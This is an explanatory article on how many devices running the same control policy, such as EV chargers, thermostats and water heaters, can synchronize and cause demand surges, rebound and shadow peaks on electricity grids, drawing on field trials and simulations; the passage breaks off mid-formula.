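# Correlated failure when many devices run the same learned control policy

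## What is a shared control policy, and why does independence between devices matter?

An electric car plugged in at home overnight usually needs only a few hours of charging, and a small program picks the hours, often those when electricity is cheapest. One home's choice hardly affects anyone else, because a charger draws about 7 kilowatts (kW), as much as two or three electric kettles. But if a million homes run the same program and it starts charging in the same minute in every home, demand rises by 7 gigawatts (GW) in that minute, more than four large nuclear reactors could supply.

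Fleets approaching that size already exist. Kraken, whose software schedules household devices for electricity suppliers, reported more than 270,000 controllable devices and 1.7 GW of flexible power, or about 6 kW per device, in *Building the largest EV VPP in the world* (2025). Four months later, it reported over 500,000 devices in *Residential VPP hits 2GW* (2025), a count that by then included heat pumps and home batteries. A company that controls many customers' devices as one resource is called an aggregator, and the resource is often called a virtual power plant (VPP). An aggregator that schedules its devices centrally can deliberately spread them out. Copies of a program that each act alone will spread out only if their circumstances differ or the designer programmed them to do so.

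A control policy is the rule by which a device turns what it senses into an action. An ordinary water heater's policy switches the element on when the water cools to a lower limit, switches it off at an upper limit, and otherwise changes nothing. *Functional role of synchronization* (Mehta and Meyn, 2025) describes how a designer can modify this rule so that the heater also responds to a signal from the grid operator. A robotaxi's control policy is far larger and turns sensor readings into steering and braking.

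A learned control policy does the same job, but its rule comes from training rather than being written by hand. The designer chooses a general form with adjustable numbers, whether two or many millions, and training on data or in simulation tunes them until the rule scores well by some measure, such as the size of the electricity bill. The maker can then copy the trained policy to every device in a fleet, just as with a hand-written one.

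Policy monoculture means that most devices of a kind run the same control policy. The term adapts "algorithmic monoculture", which *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) applied to employers and lenders who all rely on one algorithm. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to systems that share only components, such as training data. This broader sense is useful for devices too, because two brands of charger can have different programs but contain the same module or depend on the same price feed.

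Correlated failure is the failure of many devices at the same time for a common reason. "Failure" here includes cases where each device works as intended but their combined effect is harmful. For example, a charger that starts at the minute when electricity is cheapest has done its job, but many chargers starting together may cause harm.

Using the same policy on many devices is not necessarily dangerous in itself. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) warn against settling the question of monoculture with a quick analogy to agriculture. They discuss decisions about people, but the warning also applies to devices. Identical thermostats in a thousand different houses do not switch together, because the houses lose heat at different rates, while chargers with quite different programs can all start at midnight if that is when the cheap rate begins. We therefore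 need to establish how far the devices' actions depend on something they have in common, and this dependence can be expressed as a number.

### How a million small demands add up

No electricity network could carry every appliance on it at once. *A Stochastic Model for Uncontrolled Charging of Electric Vehicles Using Cluster Analysis* (2019) uses kettles and showers as its example: they would overload the network if all households ran them simultaneously, and natural variety between households makes that extremely unlikely. This is load diversity, the spreading of devices' demand over time, which keeps their joint peak far below the sum of their individual peaks. (A "load" is a device that draws electric power, or the power it draws.)

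Engineers measure load diversity by dividing the sum of the individual peaks by the joint peak. *From Barrier to Bridge* (Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues, 2026) puts this ratio at between 1.4 and 3.0 for the local lines that serve homes, so the joint peak is roughly 30 to 70 percent below the sum. The reduction can be even larger for car charging. In the simulation behind *ev-flow* (2026), 1,000 cars in the San Francisco Bay Area each start to charge as soon as the driver plugs in, and their joint peak is about a quarter of the sum. The joint peak is this low even under such a simple policy because drivers come home at different times and own chargers of different power.

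Real households are less independent than that may suggest because people keep similar hours. Anvari, Proedrou and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Driven Load Profiles and the Dynamics of Residential Electric Power Consumption*, found that the ratio of coincident to non-coincident demand across 70 homes was 0.3 to 0.4 in some intervals, with a maximum of 0.6. Load diversity is therefore only partial even before anyone installs a controller.

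The arithmetic behind it is short. Let each of N devices have a demand that varies around its average with standard deviation σ. Let ρ be the average correlation between the demands of two devices, so that ρ is 0 if the demands are independent and 1 if they rise and fall in lockstep. The variance of the total contains N individual variances of σ² each, plus a covariance of ρσ² for every ordered pair of devices, and there are N(N − 1) such pairs. The square root gives the spread of total demand:

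standard deviation of the total = σ√(N + N(N − 1)ρ)

A 7 kW charger that runs for half an hour a day at a random time has a σ of about 1 kW, and a million of them (N = 1,000,000) draw 146 megawatts (MW) on average. If they are independent, the formula gives a spread of 1 MW, under 1 percent of the average. With ρ = 0.01 the spread is 100 MW, and with ρ = 1 it is 1,000 MW.

The middle case, a correlation of 0.01, deserves the most attention because it is hard to detect but has a large effect on the fleet. Testing one charger, or even ten, would reveal almost nothing about it. Detecting it at two standard errors would take more than two years of half-hourly readings from one pair of chargers, even if successive readings were independent. Yet it makes the swings of a million-device fleet a hundred times larger than they would be if the devices were independent, because each of the roughly half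 a trillion pairs adds to the variance. The pairs together already contribute as much variance as the devices themselves when ρ reaches one in a million.

Suppose all the chargers run the same policy, and each acts on its own circumstances, such as the battery level and departure time, and on one signal that reaches the whole fleet, such as the price. If the circumstances vary independently from home to home, ρ equals the fraction of a single charger's variance that the shared signal accounts for. At ρ = 0.01, the price accounts for 1 percent of the variance in a charger's behavior, and the household's circumstances account for the other 99 percent. Making the policy follow the price more closely may well lower the owner's bill, but it also raises ρ.

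A standard deviation can mislead, though, when correlation is high. If the million chargers all run at the same time, total demand is 7 GW for half an hour a day and zero otherwise, yet the standard deviation is still 1 GW. Reading that figure as the width of a bell curve is safe for independent devices, but here it would make a daily 7 GW peak seem practically impossible.

The value of ρ also depends on the timescale. Bashir and colleagues distinguish correlation from synchronization with the example of a heatwave, which raises air conditioning use across a whole city. Those loads are strongly correlated over the day, but they stay staggered from second to second because buildings differ in insulation and in how slowly they warm, so their thermostats switch at different moments. The loads synchronize when they lose that stagger and switch on and off together. A grid operator can use a weather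 forecast to prepare for a hot afternoon, but a million compressors starting in the same second would be harder to handle because of the physics of the grid.

### What a sudden change in demand does to the grid

Alternating current cycles at a nearly constant rate, the grid frequency, which is 50 hertz (Hz) in most of the world and 60 Hz in the Americas and parts of Asia. The generators in conventional power stations are heavy machines that spin in step with it. When demand exceeds supply, the missing energy comes out of their rotation: they slow down and the frequency falls. When supply exceeds demand they speed up and it rises. Rotational energy grows with the square of speed, and from this follows the rate at which frequency starts to change after a sudden imbalance:

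initial rate of frequency change = f₀ΔP / (2E)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the imbalance in power, and E is the energy stored in all the spinning machines. If demand suddenly rises by 2 GW on a 50 Hz system with 120 gigawatt-seconds (GW·s) stored, the frequency begins to fall at 50 × 2 / (2 × 120), or about 0.42 Hz per second.

Both inputs are realistic orders of magnitude. Two gigawatts is the total that Kraken reported in July 2025. A step that large would require every device on its platform to go from zero to full power at the same moment, so the example is an upper bound for that fleet rather than a forecast. The 120 GW·s is the minimum that Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) has worked with. (British documents call this quantity inertia and write the unit as GVA.s.) The energy regulator Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026)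 approves lowering the minimum to 102 GW·s, with an intermediate stage at 110. At 102 GW·s, the same 2 GW step gives 0.49 Hz per second.

Bell's *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions* (2026), which Ofgem commissioned before it decided, gives two thresholds that show how fast these rates are. The usual legal limit in Britain is 49.5 Hz. At 48.8 Hz, automatic relays begin to cut off customers in stages to save the rest of the system from collapse. If the frequency fell steadily from 50 Hz at 0.42 Hz per second, it would reach the legal limit in 1.2 seconds and the relay threshold in just under three.

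In practice the frequency does not keep falling at the same rate, because the operator holds reserve, which is generation, storage or load kept ready to restore the balance after a sudden change. Spinning machines respond at once, without a controller. Batteries must measure the change before they act, but Bell finds that in Britain they have already taken over part of the work, and argues that any store of energy will work if it is large and quick enough. The formula describes the first moments, before the reserve responds, and treats a whole country as a single point. This simplification is reasonable. NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Supplementary Report* (2026) states that the operator's control room uses a single-point model built on the same physics, and that its reconstruction of a large disturbance on 14 March 2025 closely matches the recorded frequency. Local effects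 can still matter, because some small generators disconnect when the frequency at their own location changes too fast, which deepens the shortfall.

The severity of a surge in demand depends largely on its speed. If the same 2 GW arrives evenly over ten minutes, demand grows by a little over 3 MW each second, and power stations and batteries have time to respond. Devices that switch on within the same hour can overload a neighbourhood transformer or raise the cost of power, but they disturb the frequency of a national grid only if they switch on within seconds of each other.

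The operator also relies on independence when it judges how likely several failures are to happen together. NESO holds enough reserve to keep frequency within limits after the loss of any one large unit, but does not pay to cover every combination of simultaneous losses. That choice makes economic sense only if such combinations are rare. Two independent events that each have a 1 percent chance of occurring on a given day will coincide on one day in 10,000. If one cause can produce both, the chance of a coincidence may be close to 1 percent. Bell makes this point about British practice and adds that the events that triggered automatic disconnection there in the past twenty years all involved correlated outages. Those were mostly losses of generation and did not involve learned policies, but they show that multiplying small probabilities can understate the risk. His examples of possible future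 correlated events include a large amount of "smart" demand switching in response to a common price signal.

Demand response means changing electricity use in response to a price, a command or the state of the grid. It lets an operator call on chargers and heaters instead of another power station. Howland (2026), in *Google supersizes PJM virtual power plant to more than 1 GW*, reports that demand response revenue in PJM, a large US grid region, rose by 240 percent from 2024 to 2025 and reached $523.6 million, 88 percent of it for emergency service. Aggregators earn this revenue by deliberately giving up independence between devices, because a thousand heaters that each respond in their own time are of little use in an emergency. In *No coal for Christmas!*, Kraken celebrates "millions of devices working in sync". This kind of correlation is useful to the grid as long as the combined change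 has the size and timing that the operator expects.

### Four routes to correlated action

Devices can unexpectedly act together because of a shared signal, feedback in a system they all use, a shared flaw, or a shared update or online service. A shared signal or feedback can cause this even when every device follows its policy correctly and the policy is good for any single owner.

A shared signal, such as a price, a command or the time of day, reaches many devices at once, and the same rule turns it into the same action. Electricity prices in Britain change at fixed half-hour boundaries, so a program that waits for a cheaper rate tends to start at the boundary. Bell understands that the resulting steps are already visible in recordings of British grid frequency, though still too small to require much extra reserve. A simple timer is enough to cause them. *Collective effects and synchronization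 of demand in real-time demand response* (Han, Witthaut and colleagues, 2022) reports the same mechanism in simulated home batteries that follow one hand-written price threshold. The households' demand synchronized into extreme peaks.

Feedback through a shared system occurs when devices respond to something that their joint action changes. For example, water heaters might switch off when grid frequency drops. After a small dip, they all switch off, demand falls by more than the shortfall, and the frequency rises above normal. They then all switch back on, which starts another dip. A single heater in a laboratory could never show this because its effect on frequency is too small to measure. The cycle requires a large fleet, a strong response and some delay between measurement and action. Mehta and Meyn regard the synchronization of loads under distributed control, with "massive surges in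 power consumption", as the worst outcome of such a scheme, and they treat avoiding it as a design goal alongside providing hot water for the customer. A price can create the same kind of feedback if enough demand responds to it to move the market.

A programming error, a badly chosen setting or a gap in training can be harmless in every copy of a policy until an unusual condition triggers it. A local condition makes only a few devices fail, but a voltage dip across a region reaches every copy there within the same second. Bell suggests this could happen with wind turbines, solar panels and batteries, where similar software can put the same design error in many machines, and he doubts that compliance tests can rule it out entirely. Fixed protective settings can have a similar effect without any learned component. In July 2024, a single transmission fault in Northern Virginia led about 1.5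 GW of data-centre load to disconnect within seconds. Backup equipment gives no protection if it runs the same software. In a learned policy, the flaw may be a wrong response to an input that training never covered, which leaves no faulty line of code for an engineer to find.

A shared update or online service can make many devices act the same way at once. A maker sends new software to the whole fleet overnight, or the server that supplies prices stops responding, and a million chargers fall back on the same default, perhaps "charge now". This can happen when the grid is running normally, because the supplier's release schedule or the outage sets the timing. Updates are also the quickest way to remove a flaw from a fleet, so keeping every device on its original software would carry its own risk. Bell asks for controller updates to be managed properly, partly because the operator's grid models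 go out of date when device software changes.

These routes depend on policy monoculture to different degrees. A hidden flaw affects only the devices that share the faulty software or component. A common tariff can cause chargers from ten makers, running ten different programs, to charge at the same time, provided that all ten programs select the lowest price. Feedback requires only that devices respond in the same direction at about the same time. A server outage affects every device that relies on the server, even if the devices run different policies.

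## Why does demand surge after many devices have been held back together?

Air conditioners, heaters and refrigerators suit demand response because a short pause barely changes the temperature they maintain. A utility can switch off ten thousand air conditioners for half an hour, and few owners will notice. When the pause ends, however, total demand climbs far above its normal level and may then swing up and down for hours, even though every thermostat is working correctly. The extra demand during recovery is called rebound.

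### The cycle of a single thermostat

A thermostatic load is a heater, cooler or refrigerator that switches on and off to keep a temperature within a band. Bendtsen and Sridharan (2013), in *Efficient Desynchronization of Thermostatically Controlled Loads*, use the standard model, which consists of one equation and one switching rule. For an air conditioner, the equation is:

rate of change of θ = (θₐ − θ − sPR) / (RC)

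θ is the indoor temperature, θₐ is the outdoor temperature, and s is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. P is the rate at which the unit removes heat, R is the house's resistance to heat flow, and C is the heat needed to warm the house by one degree. The house warms towards θₐ when the unit is off and cools towards θₐ − PR when it is on. The rule switches the unit on when θ reaches the top of the band (θ₊) and off when θ reaches the bottom (θ₋), and otherwise leaves its state unchanged.

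Kundu, Sinitsyn and colleagues (2011), in *Modeling and control of thermostatically controlled loads*, solve the equation for the length of each half of the cycle:

time on = RC ln[(PR + θ₊ − θₐ) / (PR + θ₋ − θₐ)]

time off = RC ln[(θₐ − θ₋) / (θₐ − θ₊)]

Bendtsen and Sridharan give a full set of parameters: R = 2 °C per kW, C = 5 kWh per °C, P = 14 kW, a temperature band from 19.5 to 20.5 °C, and 28 °C outdoors. With these values, the unit runs for 30 minutes and stays off for 75, a cycle of 105 minutes. It removes 2.5 units of heat per unit of electricity, so it draws 5.6 kW while it runs.

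*A Phase Model Approach for Thermostatically Controlled Load Demand Response* (Bomela, Zlotnik and Li, 2018) represents this cycle as a point moving around a circle at constant speed. The point's position is the device's phase. In the example, the unit switches on at 0 degrees, switches off at 103 degrees and stays off for the remaining 257. A fleet is many points on the same circle, and total demand depends on how many are in the "on" arc.

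Normally the fleet has load diversity, meaning that the points are scattered all around the circle. Of 10,000 units with the example's parameters, about 2,855 are running at any moment, and they draw 16 MW. If the phases are independent, the total varies by only about 0.25 MW. Every on/off thermostat runs some version of the same hand-written rule, but the scattered phases keep this policy monoculture harmless.

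### A half-hour pause, worked through

Suppose a utility switches off all 10,000 units for 30 minutes and then returns control to their thermostats. For simplicity, assume the houses are identical and have no random disturbances. The model predicts the following events.

| Time | Units running | Total demand |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pause | 2,855 | 16.0 MW |
| During the pause | 0 | 0 |
| At release | 3,935 | 22.0 MW |
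| 15 minutes after release | 5,930 | 33.2 MW |
| 30 minutes | 7,950 | 44.5 MW |
| 60 minutes | 2,050 | 11.5 MW |
| 75 to 105 minutes | 0 | 0 |
| 135 minutes | 7,950 | 44.5 MW |

At release, 3,935 houses are warmer than 20.5 °C, and their units start immediately. Each unit runs for at least 30 minutes, the time it takes to cool a house from the top of the band to the bottom. Meanwhile, other houses keep reaching the top of the band, and their units start too. Demand therefore peaks half an hour after the event ends, at 2.8 times its normal level.

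The pause has squeezed the starting times of all 10,000 units, which used to be spread over 105 minutes, into the first 45 minutes after release. By 75 minutes after release, all the units have finished and none is due to start again, so demand drops to zero for half an hour before the next wave.

Nearly all of this surge comes from units running at the same time, and little of it comes from making up the cooling they missed. In the 105 minutes after release, the units use about 30 MWh, which is 7 percent more than the 28 MWh they use in a normal cycle, but their peak power is 180 percent higher than normal.

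Changing the set-point can cause the same surge without any pause. Bendtsen and Sridharan simulated 10,000 units that all received a command to raise their set-point by 0.5 °C. The equation shows that, if the houses are identical, about half of the running units stop immediately because their houses are already cooler than the new lower limit. The rest stop within 15 minutes, and no house reaches the new upper limit until 41 minutes after the command. Demand then rises to a peak of about 30 MW nearly two hours after the command. The lasting effect is to reduce average demand from 16 MW to 15 MW, but the peak is about 14 MW above the original level.

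### Why variety calms the swings but not the first peak

If the houses are identical, the swings in demand never end, because all the points move around the circle at the same speed and stay bunched. The oscillation is also undamped in Kundu and colleagues' formula for a population of identical loads. To match their simulation, they added a damping term of 0.002 per minute. At that rate, an oscillation takes more than eight hours to shrink to about a third of its size.

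Cycle lengths differ from house to house, so units that start together gradually drift out of step. Bendtsen and Sridharan repeated their simulation with heat capacities that varied by a standard deviation of 10 percent, which makes cycle lengths vary by 10 percent too. Units that start together are then about 10 minutes apart after one cycle and half an hour apart after three. By then the main swing in demand has shrunk to roughly a sixth of its original size, but three cycles take more than five hours.

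The first peak arrives too soon for these differences to help much. *Safe Protocols for Generating Power Pulses with Heterogeneous Populations* (Sinitsyn, Kundu and Backhaus, 2012) simulated 10,000 units with varied houses, varied cooling power and random temperature disturbances. Switching them all off for ten minutes cut demand from 60 MW to zero. Demand then rebounded to more than 100 MW and oscillated.

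Real devices can also synchronize. Bomela and colleagues describe field experiments in which Lakshmanan and colleagues used household refrigerators to help control grid frequency. Abruptly withdrawing many refrigerators synchronized their cycles and made the response unstable. Adding a delay to the control scheme reduced the overshoot.

### Surges when power returns after an outage

Utilities met this problem long before they could control thermostats remotely, because a power cut also holds every device back at once. They call the resulting surge "cold load pickup", and research on models of thermostatic loads began with it.

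The surge has two phases, which *Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy* (2025) describes. For the first few seconds, motors and transformers draw a high current as they energize. After that comes a longer phase of minutes to hours, in which thermostatic loads run together and demand can reach several times its normal level. The model in *A Two-Stage Service Restoration Method for Electric Power Distribution Systems* (2020) covers this longer phase. Load stays at a high level Sᵤ until some of the devices begin to finish, at time t₂, and then decays towards its normal level S_d:

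load = S_d + (Sᵤ − S_d) e^(−α(t − t₂))

The constant α sets how fast load diversity returns.

In the air conditioning example, every house is above its upper limit once an outage has lasted 75 minutes, so all 10,000 units start together when power returns. They draw 56 MW, 3.5 times the normal demand. A longer outage cannot raise this peak, but it does prolong it, since warmer houses take longer to cool. The peak lasts at most about 3.6 hours, the time needed to cool a house that has warmed all the way to 28 °C. *A Novel Feeder-level Microgrid Unit Commitment Algorithm Considering Cold-load Pickup* (2023) uses a planning model in which the peak also lasts longer after a longer outage, up to a cap.

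The largest set of measurements comes from Indianapolis, where Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Mitigate Post-Outage Load Surges*, analyzed 30,046 outages on local power lines from 2020 to 2024, using meter readings taken every 15 minutes. They divided the extra demand in the first 15 minutes after restoration by the normal demand of the affected customers. An increase of ten percentage points in the share of customers with heat pumps raised this ratio by 0.17, and the same increase for electric cars raised it by 0.16. These estimates adjust for temperature, time of day, and the length and size of the outage, but not for house size or insulation, so part of the effect may come from the kind of neighborhood where people buy heat pumps.

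The size of the surge depends heavily on the weather. Shi and colleagues trained a model to estimate how much each technology contributes to the surge. The model predicts demand and does not control any devices. Where 30 percent of customers have heat pumps, it estimates that the pumps add less than a tenth of normal demand when the temperature is above 15 °C. In very cold weather they add more than twice normal demand, because heat pumps that can't catch up on heating switch on auxiliary electric heaters. Solar panels also add to the surge, because their inverters have to wait before they reconnect, and for some minutes the grid must carry demand that the panels usually cover. Shi and colleagues modelled that delay instead of measuring it.

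They also simulated the whole city recovering from a blackout in 2035, with 30 percent of customers owning electric cars and 40 percent owning heat pumps. Restoring 30 percent of the load within 15 minutes in the evening exceeded the spare capacity in 5.7 percent of cases. Staggered car charging, brief thermostat changes and faster reconnection of solar panels reduced that to 1.9 percent.

### What happened in a neighborhood in Atlanta

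Demand response is gentler than an outage, which forces every device off, and there are fewer field measurements of the rebound that follows it. *Synchronization and Rebound Effects in Residential Loads* (Agah et al., 2024), a study for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, found both synchronization and rebound in water heaters in an Atlanta neighborhood, especially in those with high water use. It found neither in the neighborhood's heating and cooling systems.

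*Using Synchronization as an Indicator of Controllability in a Fleet of Water Heaters* (2023), by Tsybina, Lebakula and colleagues, describes the site, which has 46 occupied townhomes, all with the same model of water heater. The utility sent every home the same hourly price signal, and a neighborhood controller chose when each heater should run to keep costs down without leaving anyone short of hot water. Engineers wrote the controller's objective and constraints by hand, so it was an optimizer, not a learned control policy. The team compared two weeks of control in October and November 2022 with two weeks in September when the controller was idle.

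To measure synchronization, Tsybina and colleagues reduced each heater's record to a one (on) or a zero (off) every ten minutes. They then applied Ward's clustering, which starts with each heater as its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. If the last groups to merge are close together, the heaters have been switching at similar times. Agah and colleagues used Ward's clustering along with K-means, which sorts devices around a chosen number of typical patterns, and DBSCAN, which finds dense clusters and leaves out unusual devices. Ward's method and K-means produce groups even from random data, so comparing the results with those from an idle period matters more than the groups themselves. *The Empirical Effect of Fleet Optimization on Synchronization and Rebound Effects* (2023) made this comparison for 42 water heaters in Atlanta and found that their loads converged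 under optimization.

The effects that Tsybina and colleagues measured were modest. The evening peak moved later, as the utility wanted. After correction for the difference in average load between the periods, the neighborhood's demand fell by 0.4 kW in the hour from 6 p.m. and by 0.8 kW in the next, while a single heater can draw more than 5 kW. Over 1,436 hours of control, load tended to be higher when the heaters behaved more alike (the correlation between load and cluster distance was −0.47). The correlation was strongest (−0.63) in the hour after 10 p.m., when the daily optimization ended and rebound should appear. But the heaters also converged in the idle weeks, and Tsybina and colleagues conclude that part of the peak is probably natural, as one would expect of households that keep similar hours.

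Heat storage is one plausible reason the heating and cooling systems behaved differently. A tank of hot water keeps its heat for many hours, so an optimizer can move most of its heating to whichever hour is cheapest, and identical tanks given the same prices will tend to get similar schedules. A house gains or loses heat much faster, so less of its heating or cooling can be shifted. Water use may matter too, because a tank that a family empties during the expensive hours needs a lot of reheating afterwards, while an untouched tank needs almost none. This fits the finding about high-use heaters, and *Structural Differences between Morning and Evening Peak in Optimized Water Heaters* (2024) reports that some of the 42 heaters had little or no rebound, though its sample was too small for a statistical test.

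Mild weather may also explain the result. Atlanta usually needs little heating or cooling in late October, and a controller cannot hold back a system that is hardly running. If the heating and cooling data came from the same season, the result is weak evidence of what would happen in a heatwave or a hard frost. With so few homes, the study could also have missed a small rebound.

British trials show that heating demand can rebound after it is held back, and that the rebound may depend on how the heating is controlled. In the first winter of its EQUINOX project, National Grid found that demand rose temporarily after events in which households turned down their heat pumps. The rise was largest where an aggregator controlled the heat pumps and smaller where residents did so by hand. For the second winter, which involved more than 1,000 homes, National Grid's *Learning from trialling novel commercial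 methods* (2024) reports no rebound on average after two-hour events, although participating households had cut their demand by 48 percent. Nearly all of that winter's evidence comes from residents who used manual controls or an app, because too few homes were under aggregator control to give significant results. Residents probably turn their heating back up at slightly different times, whereas an aggregator can restore every home in the same minute. The trial also recorded demand in half-hour averages, which would hide a short spike.

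### Controls that scatter the devices again

If the surge comes from bunched phases, a controller can try to spread them out. Bendtsen and Sridharan designed one for devices that receive broadcasts from the utility but send nothing back and do not communicate with each other. It must also keep each temperature within the band the owner chose.

In their method, a device that receives a new set-point draws a random number and narrows its own band by that amount at both ends. A narrower band shortens the cycle, so devices that were in step soon drift apart. Very narrow bands would make a device switch on and off constantly, so each band widens back to its original size over a few hours.

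A slower adjustment spreads out any devices that are still bunched together. Each device adds one forced switch to its cycle, initially at a random time. It records when another device last switched before it and when the next one switched after it, then moves its forced switch to the midpoint between those times in the following cycle. Bendtsen and Sridharan prove that identical devices that repeat this end up evenly spaced around the cycle. In their simulation of 10,000 identical units, the complete method removed most of the oscillation within about one cycle.

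The random narrowing is easy to build, since a thermostat needs only a random number generator and a few extra instructions. The midpoint rule is much harder because each device must know exactly when total demand changes, either from its own measurements or from a broadcast. Ten thousand evenly spaced devices with a 105-minute cycle would switch 0.6 seconds apart, and each would change a 16 MW total by 5.6 kW. The proof also shows only that the devices eventually become evenly spaced. Calculating from its matrix, the broadest unevenness among N devices takes about 2N²/π² cycles to shrink to a third of its size. For ten devices that is 20 cycles, or a day and a half. For 10,000 it is 20 million cycles, or about 4,000 years. In a large fleet, nearly all of the benefit therefore has to come from the random narrowing, which works on the same principle as a randomized delay.

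Sinitsyn and colleagues proposed restoring the old phases instead of drawing new ones. A unit that is running when the signal arrives switches off and stores its current temperature. It then follows its thermostat for one full cycle, until it is off and back at the stored temperature, and switches on. This returns it to the point in its cycle where it was before the signal. The method needs a little memory in each device and only one-way communication. Demand still swings once in the opposite direction, but in simulation it settled after about one cycle, even when the houses varied. *Safe Protocol for Controlling Power Consumption by a Heterogeneous Population of Loads* (Kundu and Sinitsyn, 2012) develops a related method for lasting changes of set-point.

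Bendtsen and Sridharan concede that a large peak right after a common set-point change is hard to avoid even with their method. They suggest that utilities avoid simple step changes and use a central controller like the one Kundu and colleagues designed, which keeps adjusting the set-point as total demand responds. But that controller assumes nearly identical devices and little random disturbance, and Kundu and colleagues say their model cannot support such a design when those assumptions fail.

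## Why do smart devices crowd into the same cheap hours?

Devices can bunch together every day without any intervention by a utility, because a clock can trigger them. Many thermostats, chargers and batteries respond to a signal that their own demand does not change, such as the time, a factory schedule, a fixed tariff or a price posted in advance. The cheapest hour therefore stays equally cheap however many devices use it, even if the local transformer is already overloaded. How tightly the devices bunch depends mainly on how narrow the cheap period is and how freely each device can shift its demand into it. Prices that move when devices respond can also make demand oscillate, which is a separate problem.

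### Thermostats that reheat homes before sunrise

Smart thermostats often let a house cool at night and warm it again before the owner gets up. This reduction, called a setback, limits heating much as a demand response event does, and demand rebounds in the morning.

In *Unintended consequences of smart thermostats in the transition to electrified heating* (2022), Lee and Zhang used data that ecobee thermostat owners had agreed to donate, from a sample that Rives (2022) puts at 2,200 customers. Their main result, as quoted in Utility Dive, was that the average morning peak in heating demand was 40 percent higher in these data than in earlier estimates. Those estimates had agreed fairly well across methods and regions, but none accounted for automated setbacks, whose schedules are simple hand-written rules.

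The 40 percent figure comes from comparing thermostat records with other researchers' estimates, not with data from similar homes that have ordinary thermostats. People who buy a smart thermostat and donate its data may heat their homes differently from their neighbors. The evidence for a morning peak is good, but part of the difference in the peak's size could come from the sample.

Lee and Zhang measured when heating runs, but the strain on the electricity grid is a projection, because most of this heating does not yet use heat pumps, which are still fairly rare. Zhang told Utility Dive that there was no such problem yet, but expected one as the northeastern United States electrifies its heating. New York's grid operator expects its annual peak to move from summer to winter in the mid-2030s. The projection of grid strain holds only if people who switch to heat pumps keep similar night setbacks.

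Zhang also distinguishes two effects on different timescales. Heat pumps that start at the same moment can overload a small local network, such as the one in Cornell's graduate housing, so each heat pump there waits a random time before starting. This fix is easy but does little about the larger effect, a whole region needing heat in the same early hours, before solar panels produce much. Zhang recommends much better insulation to address this.

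### A tariff that moves the evening peak to the night

A time-of-use tariff makes electricity cheaper during fixed hours, usually at night. *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized experiment on such prices with 202 electric cars in Alberta, Canada. From July 2023, the owners of 70 cars earned 3.5 Canadian cents per kWh for charging at home between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. or between 10 a.m. and 2 p.m., a discount of about 19 percent. A control group of 62 cars stayed on a flat price. The owners of the remaining 70 cars let an app schedule their charging.

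Alberta still has too few electric cars to strain many real transformers, so the researchers simulated them. They grouped the cars in tens, added the typical demand of ten homes, and compared the total with a transformer capacity of 12 to 24 kW. The cars in a group were not neighbors, but the charging was real, and random assignment makes it likely that the discount caused the differences between the groups.

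The discount worked as intended for each owner. Charging in the cheap hours rose by 54 percent, and overloads in the expensive hours fell by about 70 percent. But overloads in the cheap hours rose by 133 percent, with a sharp jump just after 10 p.m. Bailey and colleagues call these new peaks "shadow peaks".

The cheap and expensive periods each last 12 hours. Over the whole day, by the study's estimates, the total energy above the transformers' capacity rose by only about a tenth, much less than 133 percent, because the discount mostly moved overloads from the evening to the night. But a transformer must be able to handle peak demand, which was 24 percent higher with the discount than in the control group.

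Bailey and colleagues explain the result with an old rule for sizing a transformer:

required capacity = sum over all homes of (q + λKσ)

Here q is a home's average demand at peak times, σ measures how irregular that demand is, and λ is a safety margin. K measures how closely the home's irregularities match those of the whole group. A car charger raises σ because it draws far more power than most appliances, and a shared cheap period raises K. For ten similar homes, K is about 0.32 if their demand varies independently and 1 if it rises and falls together, so synchronization alone can triple the spare capacity the transformer needs.

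The app-controlled cars show that owners had enough spare charging time to avoid this. The app made cars on the same virtual transformer take turns charging, and their maximum demand was 17 percent below the control group's. Owners overrode the app in fewer than 1 percent of cases. However, more cars dropped out of this group than the others, partly because of a password problem that mainly affected Teslas.

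### A new peak at one in the morning

*Herding from Uncoordinated Smart Charging of EVs* (Samende, Akshaya and colleagues, 2025) reports a British trial of 96 households whose electric cars tended to charge at the same times, even though an aggregator, ev.energy, scheduled them. The aggregator set each car to charge in the cheapest hours of the household's own tariff, typically between 23:30 and 05:30. It had no information about the local network and no reason to spread the cars out. The paper describes this as optimization against the tariff and doesn't mention a learned control policy.

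The 96 homes were scattered across the country, so they could not overload any one street. The researchers fed the recorded charging into simulations of two local networks, a semi-urban one with 120 homes and an urban one with 205. They varied the share of homes with a car from 10 to 80 percent, tried two transformer sizes for each network, and placed the cars near the transformer, far from it, or at random. Homes without cars had the same demand in every run.

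When 10 to 20 percent of homes had electric cars, charging was spread broadly over the cheap hours and had little effect. Above 20 percent, a distinct peak formed around 01:00, when the aggregator's tariff was lowest. This peak was about as high as the usual evening peak when 20 to 30 percent of homes had cars, and consistently higher above 30 percent. It reached at most 2.4 times the evening peak in the semi-urban network with the smaller transformer, and 4.0 times in the other cases. Voltage also dipped at night, and the imbalance between the three phases of the supply grew.

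The threshold was 30 percent in all twelve combinations of network, transformer and placement. Samende and colleagues take this to mean that the effect may be universal, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because all twelve combinations used the same charging records, and moving a car along the street or fitting a larger transformer hardly changes the total demand. Covering 80 percent of the urban network's homes also requires 164 cars, far more than the trial had, so some records presumably appear more than once. Copies of one car charge at exactly the same times, which would exaggerate the peak.

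The paper's subtitle calls the trial "a real-life demonstration". The trial charged real cars, but no single transformer supplied them all, so the overload did not actually happen. The paper proposes paying aggregators to keep their demand within a set band, but it reports no measured reduction in the peak from this.

### Why precise prices make the peak sharper

A charger can choose among several equally cheap hours under a tariff with one cheap night rate, but not under a price that changes every 15 minutes. In *Price-Optimized EV and Heat-Pump Scheduling Can Exceed Uncoordinated Feeder Peaks*, Hein, Wagner and colleagues (2026) simulated every car and heat pump minimizing its own bill under such changing prices. They wrote the optimization by hand, so the policy is not learned.

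For a single car on a single night, the problem is to choose the charging power p(t) in each quarter-hour so as to

minimize the sum of c(t) p(t) Δt

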